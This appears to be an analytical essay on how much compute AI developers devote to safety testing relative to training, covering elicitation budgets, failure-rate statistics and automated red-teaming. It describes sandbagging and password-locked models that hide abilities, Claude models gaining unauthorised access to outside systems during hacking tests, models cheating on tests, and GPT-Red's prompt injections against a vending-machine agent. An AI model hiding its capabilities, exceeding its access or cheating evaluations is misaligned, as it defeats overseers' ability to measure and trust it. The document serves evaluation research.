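OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one use of compute, researchers will find other uses for it, and it cites staff accounts of this happening. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives a compatible but more critical reading of the same data, saying that the compute "moved rather than stopped" even at a company that wanted the restrictions to work. OpenAI says training and experiments moved to other models, so there is little sign that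 the restrictions freed up compute for safety testing.

The chart covers only a few weeks of the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. It leaves out pre-training and customer use, so readers can't work out the total training compute for Astra or any other model from it.

According to a note to the chart, between July 20 and August 6 OpenAI used most of the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments to test whether its safety and security improvements were working. This was less than a month before GPT-6 Astra came out.

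Even so, the share is weak evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI tested Astra. The improvements included stronger isolation of the environments where models run, and testing that isolation is different from measuring what Astra could do if it escaped. The share was also high partly because OpenAI had stopped so much other work. With ordinary training on hold, even a small amount of testing could make up most of the compute still in use. OpenAI did not give the number of GPU-hours, and when it announced the evidence about Astra's hacking ability, it did not say how much compute the underlying tests had used.

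OpenAI also published figures on its researchers' use of AI coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. This inference is part of research compute, but the dollar figures are hard to convert to GPU-hours because the prices include whatever margin OpenAI makes.

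OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme developed by Epoch AI. One of the scheme's six phases, "Run", combines training runs, evaluation runs, hardware and serving, so even if OpenAI published exact numbers for each phase, they would not separate testing from training. The numbers would also cover only the agents' own tokens, not the compute used by the runs they launch. An agent might use a few thousand tokens to launch a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for a week.

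### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has come closest to regularly reporting its safety compute. On September 17, 2026, the company estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. Anthropic also estimated that AI-led research and development had used about 12%, according to EconoTimes.

The two percentages should not be added, since they may overlap. If Claude, Anthropic's model, led a safety experiment, the same GPU-hours could reasonably count towards both. The 12% is also easy to confuse with the 26% published that day. According to IT之家, Anthropic found that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% measures work rather than compute, and is for a different month.

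Anthropic explained in some detail how it arrived at the 26%. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI was doing. Anthropic used this method to measure automation, not to decide which computing jobs counted as safety.

The 6% figure leaves out safety classifiers and research that improves both safety and capability. Suppose 6 of every 100 GPU-hours go to research that improves only safety, and another 5 go to research that improves both. Anthropic's more cautious method would give 6%, while a company that counted both types of research would report 11%.

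Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage does not directly measure the company's overall effort on safety. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may use almost no compute. But any company with a low figure could say the same, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether its safety research needed little compute or the company did little of it.

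Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or about $340 million a week, and more than half of that went to research and development. If spending in mid-July was at least as high, the 6% safety share was a substantial sum, more than $10 million for the week.

Converting the 6% into a ratio of testing to training compute would require knowing what share of safety compute goes to testing and how much compute the final training run used. EconoTimes calls the category "safety work", which could well include tests before release, while IT之家 calls it safety research, which might not. Assuming the final run takes a tenth of research compute, close to the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the ratio would be 30% if testing made up half of safety compute and 0.6% if it made up a hundredth. Both ratios are consistent with what Anthropic published.

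A single week may not be typical. A large training run that started on July 21 would have lowered the safety share without any change in safety work. Anthropic calls its numbers a snapshot and expects them to change if AI companies agree to slow down together. It said it tracks compute partly to support rules for such a slowdown, such as reserving some compute for safety or limiting how much compute AI research agents can use.

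Anthropic produced the 6% figure itself, and no outside check of it is known. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November the company had begun working with the embedded evaluators who are to monitor such figures.

METR's October assessment shows what such access can involve, although it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, not how the company divides its compute. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. On similar terms, an evaluator could say whether the 6% was accurate without revealing what the individual jobs were. Access might not remove every doubt, though. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about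 it too.

### Partial figures from other companies

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an outside analysis, uses publications as a rough guide to priorities at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards, and 59 OpenAI and 86 Anthropic blog posts that go back further. It used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then classified each item as safety or not and estimated how the safety share had changed over time at each company.

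This method needs no cooperation from the companies. But titles are a weak basis for classifying papers, and, as noted in the analysis, DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to the other companies' blogs. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret, which would make safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. And counting papers does not measure the compute used for them, since one experiment might run for an afternoon on a single GPU and another for months on thousands.

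Some Chinese developers have published more about what they spend on developing models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute, and DeepSeek gave a direct development cost for V3. Outsiders would still need to know how much compute each company used to test a particular model before they could calculate the ratio of testing to training compute.

OpenAI paid for $400,000 worth of inference tokens used in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation concerned an incident that had already happened, so this figure does not show how much OpenAI had spent on testing the models beforehand.

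None of these figures is a testing ratio for a named model. The table lists the main ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Period | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, promised | Superintelligence alignment research (all safety work, in OpenAI's later account) | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 | Kahn | No audit known; insiders said the team got far less |
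| About 20% | Monitoring of OpenAI's models | Inference compute being monitored | Estimate from August 2026 | OpenAI | None known |
| More than half | Tests of safety and security improvements | GPUs for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments | July 20 to August 6, 2026 | OpenAI | None known |
| Down 59.2%; up 17.2% | GPUs for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models; on other models | Each group's earlier allocation | Week after August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | None known |
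| About 6% | Anthropic's safety work, without classifiers or dual-purpose research | AI research and development compute | July 13–20, 2026 | EconoTimes, IT之家 | None known |
| About 12% | AI-led research at Anthropic | AI research and development compute | July 13–20, 2026 | EconoTimes | None known |

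## How more test compute reveals hidden capabilities

Extra compute changes the results of some safety tests a great deal but barely affects others. If it never changed a result, outsiders would learn little from a published ratio of testing compute to training compute.

### How testers use extra compute

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. With more tokens, it can check its steps and try another approach when one fails. But extra reasoning can stop helping. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time a model responded, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks there. They also cite research in which longer runs made results worse.

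An agent, a model that works with tools, needs a much larger budget. In a hacking test it might scan a network, try a known flaw, read the error message and try something else. Each step uses tokens, and if the agent reaches the testers' limit on total tokens before it finishes, they record a failure. A long run can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, which is 200,000 tokens for some of the models McFadyen and colleagues tested. They dealt with this through compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary.

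Testers can also run the same task many times and either count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds or have a person or another model pick the best answer. Repetition helps because the software chooses each token partly at random, so a model that fails once may succeed the next time.

Finding better prompts and tools takes compute. Suppose testers write 50 versions of the instructions and try each on 20 practice tasks, at 1 million tokens a run. The search uses 1 billion tokens before the real test begins. The practice tasks have to be different from the test tasks. Otherwise the testers may choose a version that was merely lucky on the test tasks and report a score that is too high.

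Finally, testers can fine-tune the model. METR describes training it to stop refusing harmful requests, since refusals may hide an ability, or training it to do better at the kind of task in the test. A short run on 100 million tokens would take 0.0005% as much compute as training the same model on 20 trillion. Paying people to prepare the examples may well cost more than the compute.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

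If a model has probability p of succeeding at each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% with 10 attempts, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. A tester who stopped after 10 attempts would probably see no success and might conclude that the model couldn't do the task, even though a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

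The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same each time. An average score can hide large differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts at a set of 200 tasks. If it has a 0.5% chance on every task, 100 attempts at each will solve about 39% of the set. But if it always solves one task and never solves the other 199, its average is also 0.5%, and more attempts will not solve any of the others.

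Results on Humanity's Last Exam fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 41.7% of the questions when they could use 5 million tokens in a single run. When the same budget was split across ten shorter runs, and any correct answer counted, they solved 60.6%. If all the questions were equally hard, ten independent runs would have solved about 90%, even if the smaller budget had halved each run's chance of success. The models probably fell short of that because some questions were beyond them however often they tried.

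The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. In a "capture the flag" hacking exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, so it is clear whether it has succeeded. A novice with 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions, five of them correct, has no comparable way to tell which are correct, and picking one at random still gives a 0.5% chance of success.

An imperfect checker helps only up to a point. If it approves every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, and about 5 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it will approve those 5 and about 10 wrong ones. Someone who picks an approved answer at random will be right about a third of the time, and more attempts will not improve those odds.

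### Hacking tests with larger budgets

The best evidence that more test compute can reveal a dangerous capability comes from hacking tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes experiments by AISI and the security company Irregular. Each ran some of its private tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

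The newer models kept improving as the token limit rose, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A company that stopped testing at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At the same pace, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt, so each equal gain takes far more tokens than the last.

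Even so, the AISI runs cost only about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. If every attempt used all 50 million tokens, the total would be about 18 billion tokens, which would take roughly 0.03% of the compute needed to train the same model on 20 trillion tokens. The true share might be lower, because an agent rereads its own record at each step and the software can often reuse earlier calculations.

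AISI acknowledges that it could not separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, and that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

McFadyen and colleagues later analysed the results of ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 hacking tasks. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt.

They also looked at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the institute's research, estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. No model finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still making progress at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, probably because the remaining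 steps were too hard for it. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

### Where the curves flatten

Hacking may be an unusually favourable case, so McFadyen and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in other fields. They tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same software and had ten runs at each task, and it could retry its answer in every run. In five runs, it was told whether each answer was correct. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

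| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) | At the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Still rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Newer models mostly still rising |
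| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Flat for most models |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Flat for all six models |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the gain varied widely between models and the experiment used only 12 problems, so solving one more raises a score by 8 points. The last column also uses a generous definition of "rising". McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as rising if it gained at least 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, which is a pace of 1 point per tenfold increase.

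The gain also depends on the starting budget. The two software tests show almost no gain when the budget is raised from the top of the usual range. But AISI reports that raising it from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on them by about 25%. A developer that tests at 1 million tokens could therefore substantially underestimate what a model can do, while one that already allows 16 million has little reason to double the limit.

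AISI attributes the differences to compute helping most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and least when feedback is weak or absent, as in HealthBench. AISI also cautions that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

A flat curve can also result from how the testers set up the test. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but dividing the budget among ten runs raised the share of cases with a good answer from 50% to 78%. This result counts the best of the ten answers, and a user who received all ten would still have to work out which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only a model's first or last answer within a run, results fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

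### Feedback and the division of the budget

Letting a model try again raised its scores on all five tests, but the benefit of telling it whether it was right varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 and 13.

Whether giving the model feedback on its attempts makes a test more realistic depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out whether an exploit has worked, so a test with this feedback may reflect what an attacker could do. Someone making a pathogen might wait weeks for an unclear result.

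Without feedback, models often stopped making progress long before they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten of these runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The compute a company budgets for testing can therefore be much larger than the compute it uses, and the testing ratio should count only the compute used.

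The best way to divide a budget also differs from test to test. On HealthBench, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total budget passed about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the crossover came only between 23 million and 30 million tokens, because each run needed many tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from being restarted, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split ten ways.

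### Longer tasks and newer models

A fixed budget penalises long tasks most. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own, AISI compared the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded with the time a skilled person would need. A task that took a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, depending on the set of tasks. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software.

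The amount of test compute affects a popular measure of progress called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. AISI uses a stricter 80% threshold. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon for hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

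When AISI later raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend for models from the past year also became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. If a company set its threshold at eight hours of expert work, the token budget could determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

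The horizon depends so heavily on the budget partly because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently, while their efficiency improved less evenly. If a developer keeps the same token limit from one model to the next, its tests may miss more of each new model's capabilities. AISI mentions a software-rebuilding test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

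A rise in test compute does not always mean that testers are trying harder. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more compute: they take on larger tasks, and they use more on tasks of the same size. If a developer replaces one-hour tasks with ten-hour tasks, its token use might rise five to ten times. Its testing ratio would rise too, even though the agents had no more compute for a task of a given size.

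### Effort as a share of training cost

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on catastrophic risks, counted capabilities that a model could gain for a small share of its training cost. A model reached ASL-3, a level requiring much stronger protections, if it could significantly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself (Anthropic, 2023). A model also reached this level if it would meet either condition after improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools, that cost less than 1% of its total training cost.

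The 1% was part of the definition of a dangerous model, not a promise to spend 1% of training cost on testing. A model that cost $500 million to train would meet the definition if someone could bring out a dangerous ability for less than $5 million. The policy's tests for autonomy were much smaller, with five sample tasks, ten tries at each, and up to about $1,000 of inference per try, for a total of up to about $50,000. The fine-tuning it also called for would have added to this.

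Anthropic tried to cover the difference with a safety margin, designing its evaluations to trigger before a model reached the abilities it was worried about. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. By the repeated-attempt formula, though, a model with a 10% chance per try has only a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it would fail such a task about a third of the time.

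In 2023, Tom Davidson and co-authors compared the gains from techniques such as prompting, tools and fine-tuning with the gains from more training compute. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining". METR cites their paper in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier. Under the template, a developer whose models are advanced enough repeats its full evaluation at least every six months, in case these techniques have improved. The 2026 experiments showed that testers can also get large gains on some tasks without any new technique, by letting the model work for longer.

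Later policies compare the testers with possible attackers instead. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, the question is whether researchers could get useful results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Microsoft's framework similarly bases the testing effort on the resources of people who might misuse the model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, is less specific. In its main text, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but doesn't state that effort as a share of training cost.

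For misuse, it makes more sense to measure test spending against an attacker's resources than against training cost. If the cost of training rises from $500 million to $5 billion, a testing budget of 1% rises from $5 million to $50 million, but a criminal group has no more money than before. Still, an auditor could check a percentage more easily than a promise of "significant effort", which could mean almost anything.

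### Problems that compute cannot fix

Testers can have plenty of compute and still use it badly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps. It also reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. In that case, staff time seems to have been a tighter limit than compute.

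A model can also fail a task a thousand times because the task is badly designed. The instructions may be ambiguous, a tool may be broken, or the scoring software may reject a correct answer. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a person to read the records and summarise why the model had failed, in case it had given up early or got stuck in a loop. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a protocol for elicitation experiments and a 2025 article on why the institute reads its agents' transcripts.

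Some tests need expertise that testers may not have. If nobody on the team can tell a workable laboratory method from a plausible mistake, having the model generate more methods will not help. The team may also not know which software tools a skilled attacker would give the model.

When a model scores close to 100% on a test, a larger token budget raises the testing ratio but can reveal almost nothing, so the testers need harder tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking tests, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task.

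Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeated attempts do little to help, because a model that detects a test and fails it on purpose will probably do so every time. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that a future model might hide its abilities this way. The elicitation rules in the EU's Code of Practice also require testers to reduce this risk.

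To study hidden capabilities, researchers have trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning these models on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password, which is a reason to include fine-tuning in a test programme. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and had good examples to train on. Testers may have neither if a model is better than they are at the task or hides its ability in a more complex way.

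### Plotting scores against budgets

Two companies can use the same amount of test compute and learn very different things. Suppose one runs the 100-billion-token programme described earlier, with 1,000 tasks, 100 attempts at each and a limit of 1 million tokens per attempt. The other uses the same number of tokens on 100 tasks, with 20 attempts at each and a limit of 50 million. If they trained their models on the same amount of data, their testing ratios are equal. The first company has a good chance of catching rare successes on short tasks. But with its 1-million-token limit, it would report no successes on an exercise like The Last Ones, however many attempts it made, because no model finished that exercise with less than 30 million tokens.

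A plot of the score against the token budget would show readers whether the score was still rising when the test ended, which total compute alone can't show. If a model solves 4% of a set of hacking tasks at 1 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens, a larger budget of the same kind would probably not reveal much more. If it solves 4%, 11% and 19% at those budgets, the company stopped the test while the score was still rising.

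METR (2026) offers a similar rule for what to report. If more spending hardly changes a score, the score alone is enough, as long as the testers spent a reasonable amount. If more spending raises the score a lot, the measure must account for the spending. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to describe how they ran the test, including the number of attempts and any feedback, and to compare old and new models over the same range of budgets.

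Evaluators still have to decide where to stop. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's and Irregular's tests, this cost fell at first as a larger budget allowed more successes, then rose as failed runs continued. An attacker with little money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. That point is less informative about a government that would pay ten times as much for one success. For such an attacker, the better stopping point is where the model no longer solves any new tasks, and AISI is trying to define minimum budgets on this basis.

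The plot takes almost no extra compute. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens of a 50-million-token run, it would have failed with a limit of 10 million and succeeded with one of 15 million, assuming the limit doesn't affect its approach. A company that has kept its logs can therefore work out the score at every smaller budget without rerunning the test.

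## How much red-teaming it takes to find failures

One success in a capability test can show that a model is able to do a task, but when testers check safeguards and behaviour, they are looking for failures that may be very rare. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99,999 times out of 100,000 will look perfect in most small tests, but it may fail every day once millions of people use it.

### The rule of three

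The arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to failures too. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen none can work out how large p would have to be for their clean result to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If testers run n trials and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%. If they see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

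To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, testers need 300,000 trials without a failure. At 5,000 tokens each, those trials use 1.5 billion tokens. By the T/(3D) formula, this is about 0.0025% of training compute for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Tests of agents use much more compute. At 1 million tokens per trial, 300,000 trials would take 0.5% of training compute.

Whether a failure rate of one in 100,000 is low enough depends on how many people use the model. If customers have 100 million conversations a day, that rate allows 1,000 failures a day. To show that the model fails less than once a day, testers would need to run 300 million trials without a failure. Even at 5,000 tokens each, those trials would use 2.5% as much compute as training.

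### Assumptions behind the bound

The trials have to be independent. If testers run 300 prompts 1,000 times each, they have 300,000 trials, but most of what they learn is about those 300 prompts. If the model never fails, they can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of prompts of that kind cause frequent failures.

The testers also have to notice the failures. If the grading software misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. AISI faced this problem when it counted models' attempts to cheat on its tests. It checked its monitor against examples that people had identified, but still described the counts as lower bounds.

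Finally, the trials have to resemble the situations in which the model will work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how narrow the dangerous situations can be. In July 2026 the company disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In August it found a fourth incident in relevant transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

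If each incident appeared in one transcript, a random sample of 300,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 0.25% chance of including any of them. But all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when a configuration error had connected it. Testers who had set up that situation deliberately might have seen the behaviour after far fewer runs. Anthropic's scan also used compute, but it examined records of earlier work, so it would not count as testing compute.

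### Attackers who search for weaknesses

The rule of three applies only if future users choose their inputs much as the testers did, which attackers don't. If one phrasing in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, a test of 300,000 random phrasings would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who learns from each refusal might find it in a few hundred attempts, then keep using it or post it online.

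Anthropic's public challenge for one of its safeguards involved about as many trials as the example above. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system, trying to get past eight levels. Four teams passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked at every level. If the participants had sent 300,000 ordinary questions instead, they might well have found no failures, and the rule of three would have given a reassuring result.

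The quality of the attack can matter more than the number of trials. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated attack systems on a standard set of harmful requests. Against Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, the weakest system succeeded on 4% of requests, two others on 36% and 60%, and the strongest on 96%. A language model had designed the strongest system over several rounds of trial and selection. Another model judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human reviewers 88.5% of the time, so grading errors cannot explain a gap that large. A developer that used only the weakest system could run it many times and still badly underestimate the danger.

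### How success grows with more attempts

In 2024 John Hughes and co-authors tested persistent attacks by sending models up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each harmful request. At least one version worked for 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the way success rose with the number of attempts is still useful. The logarithm of the success rate roughly followed a power law, shrinking by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in attempts.

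For example, suppose a developer finds that attackers succeed on 30% of requests with 100 attempts each and on 50% with 1,000. The power law predicts 67% with 10,000 attempts and 79% with 100,000. The success rate rises slowly because some requests are much harder than others, but it keeps rising well past 1,000 attempts, so a developer that stops there has not found the highest rate attackers can reach.

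But the developer can estimate the result of 10,000 attempts without making them. In 2025 Erik Jones and co-authors, including researchers at Anthropic, used a similar idea to forecast rare behaviours in ordinary use. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would behave harmfully, even when such behaviour was too rare to appear in a few responses. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they sampled more prompts, which let the researchers forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

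A company that forecasts well could therefore learn more from a small test than another company does from a large one, and report a lower testing ratio. But like the rule of three, the forecasts assume that later prompts will resemble earlier ones, and a new kind of attack can make them useless.

Attackers also get more from each attempt if they can adapt. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target. One version made independent attempts, while the other revised its attack after seeing the target's responses. More queries helped both versions, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased.

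### GPT-Red

The paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI is mainly about GPT-Red, a model the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. The attacker can put the instructions in the chat itself (direct injection) or hide them in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection).

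OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made another model fail, and the defending models earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used several defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks.

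The whole safety training run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest ever documented.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by recreating the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red's extra training explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 without that training did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing any first. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first, though not as well as GPT-Red.

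GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate set of ten data-theft exercises, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

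OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But on the types of indirect attack and the scenarios that OpenAI had held out of training, GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and just under 50%, depending on the set. These tests were especially hard, since OpenAI had chosen attacks that worked well against earlier models. Even so, the 0.05% figure alone would give a far more favourable impression of the model than the other results.

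The comparison with people has limits too. The scenarios and goals were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red also had less training in long conversations, image-based attacks, and getting models to answer harmful requests.

### Where to count the training of an attacker

GPT-Red is hard to count in the testing ratio because OpenAI used it for both testing and training. The company ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 to measure how well the new model resisted attacks, and also used it to generate attacks that GPT-5.6 learned from in training.

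The largest job, training GPT-Red, is harder to classify. OpenAI describes it as "an unprecedented amount of compute dedicated purely for improving safety". But companies that cared little about safety would still have a commercial reason to build an agent that ignores malicious emails. OpenAI reports that the new training left GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities unaffected, so the run does not look like capability research either.

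The compute used to train GPT-Red probably fits best under safety research. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so the training run did not test GPT-5.6, and OpenAI can use the trained attacker on many later models. A company that counted the run as testing for one release would also be tempted to count it again for the next.

How the developer counts the attacker's training could affect the ratio more than anything else. Take the imaginary model from earlier, with 20 trillion tokens of initial training and 5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, whose tests used 0.125% as much compute as its training. If the developer used as much compute to train an attacker as it used for the model's reinforcement learning, the attacker's training would equal 25% of the model's training compute. Counting it as testing would raise the ratio about 200-fold. But the attacker also supplied training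 material for the new model, much as a teacher model does. If the developer added the attacker's training to the denominator for that reason, the ratio would fall to 0.1%. An outsider could interpret either figure only if the developer listed the attacker's training separately.

### Automated attacks and bug bounties

Anthropic has compared automated red-teaming with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026, according to its *Previous goals*, the company set a target for January 2027 of having an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of all its bounty participants. The method had to work against the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

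On October 19, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had paired eight questions from bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026, with three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for 24 combinations. For each combination, the company compared the automated system's result with the best human submission. The system's result was better in 23 and tied in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

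The test is demanding because the system has to beat the best human submission each time. But Anthropic designed the test and judged the results itself, and it has not yet published the longer account it promised. The eight questions are also weak evidence of how the system would do on a threat nobody had thought to include. And the announcement covers only biological weapons classifiers, although the original goal also included chemical weapons.

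Anthropic also did not publish how much compute the system used. A 48-hour run could use one GPU or thousands, and the company may have used more compute to develop the system than to run it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much compute it takes to replace a given amount of human effort.

The jailbreak challenge described by HackerOne gives a rough idea of how much work and money a ratio of testing compute to training compute would leave out. If its 300,000 chats averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would have used about 0.0025% as much compute as training a model on 20 trillion tokens. If the 339 participants spent an average of 20 hours each, they worked nearly 6,800 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Anthropic also paid $55,000 in rewards.

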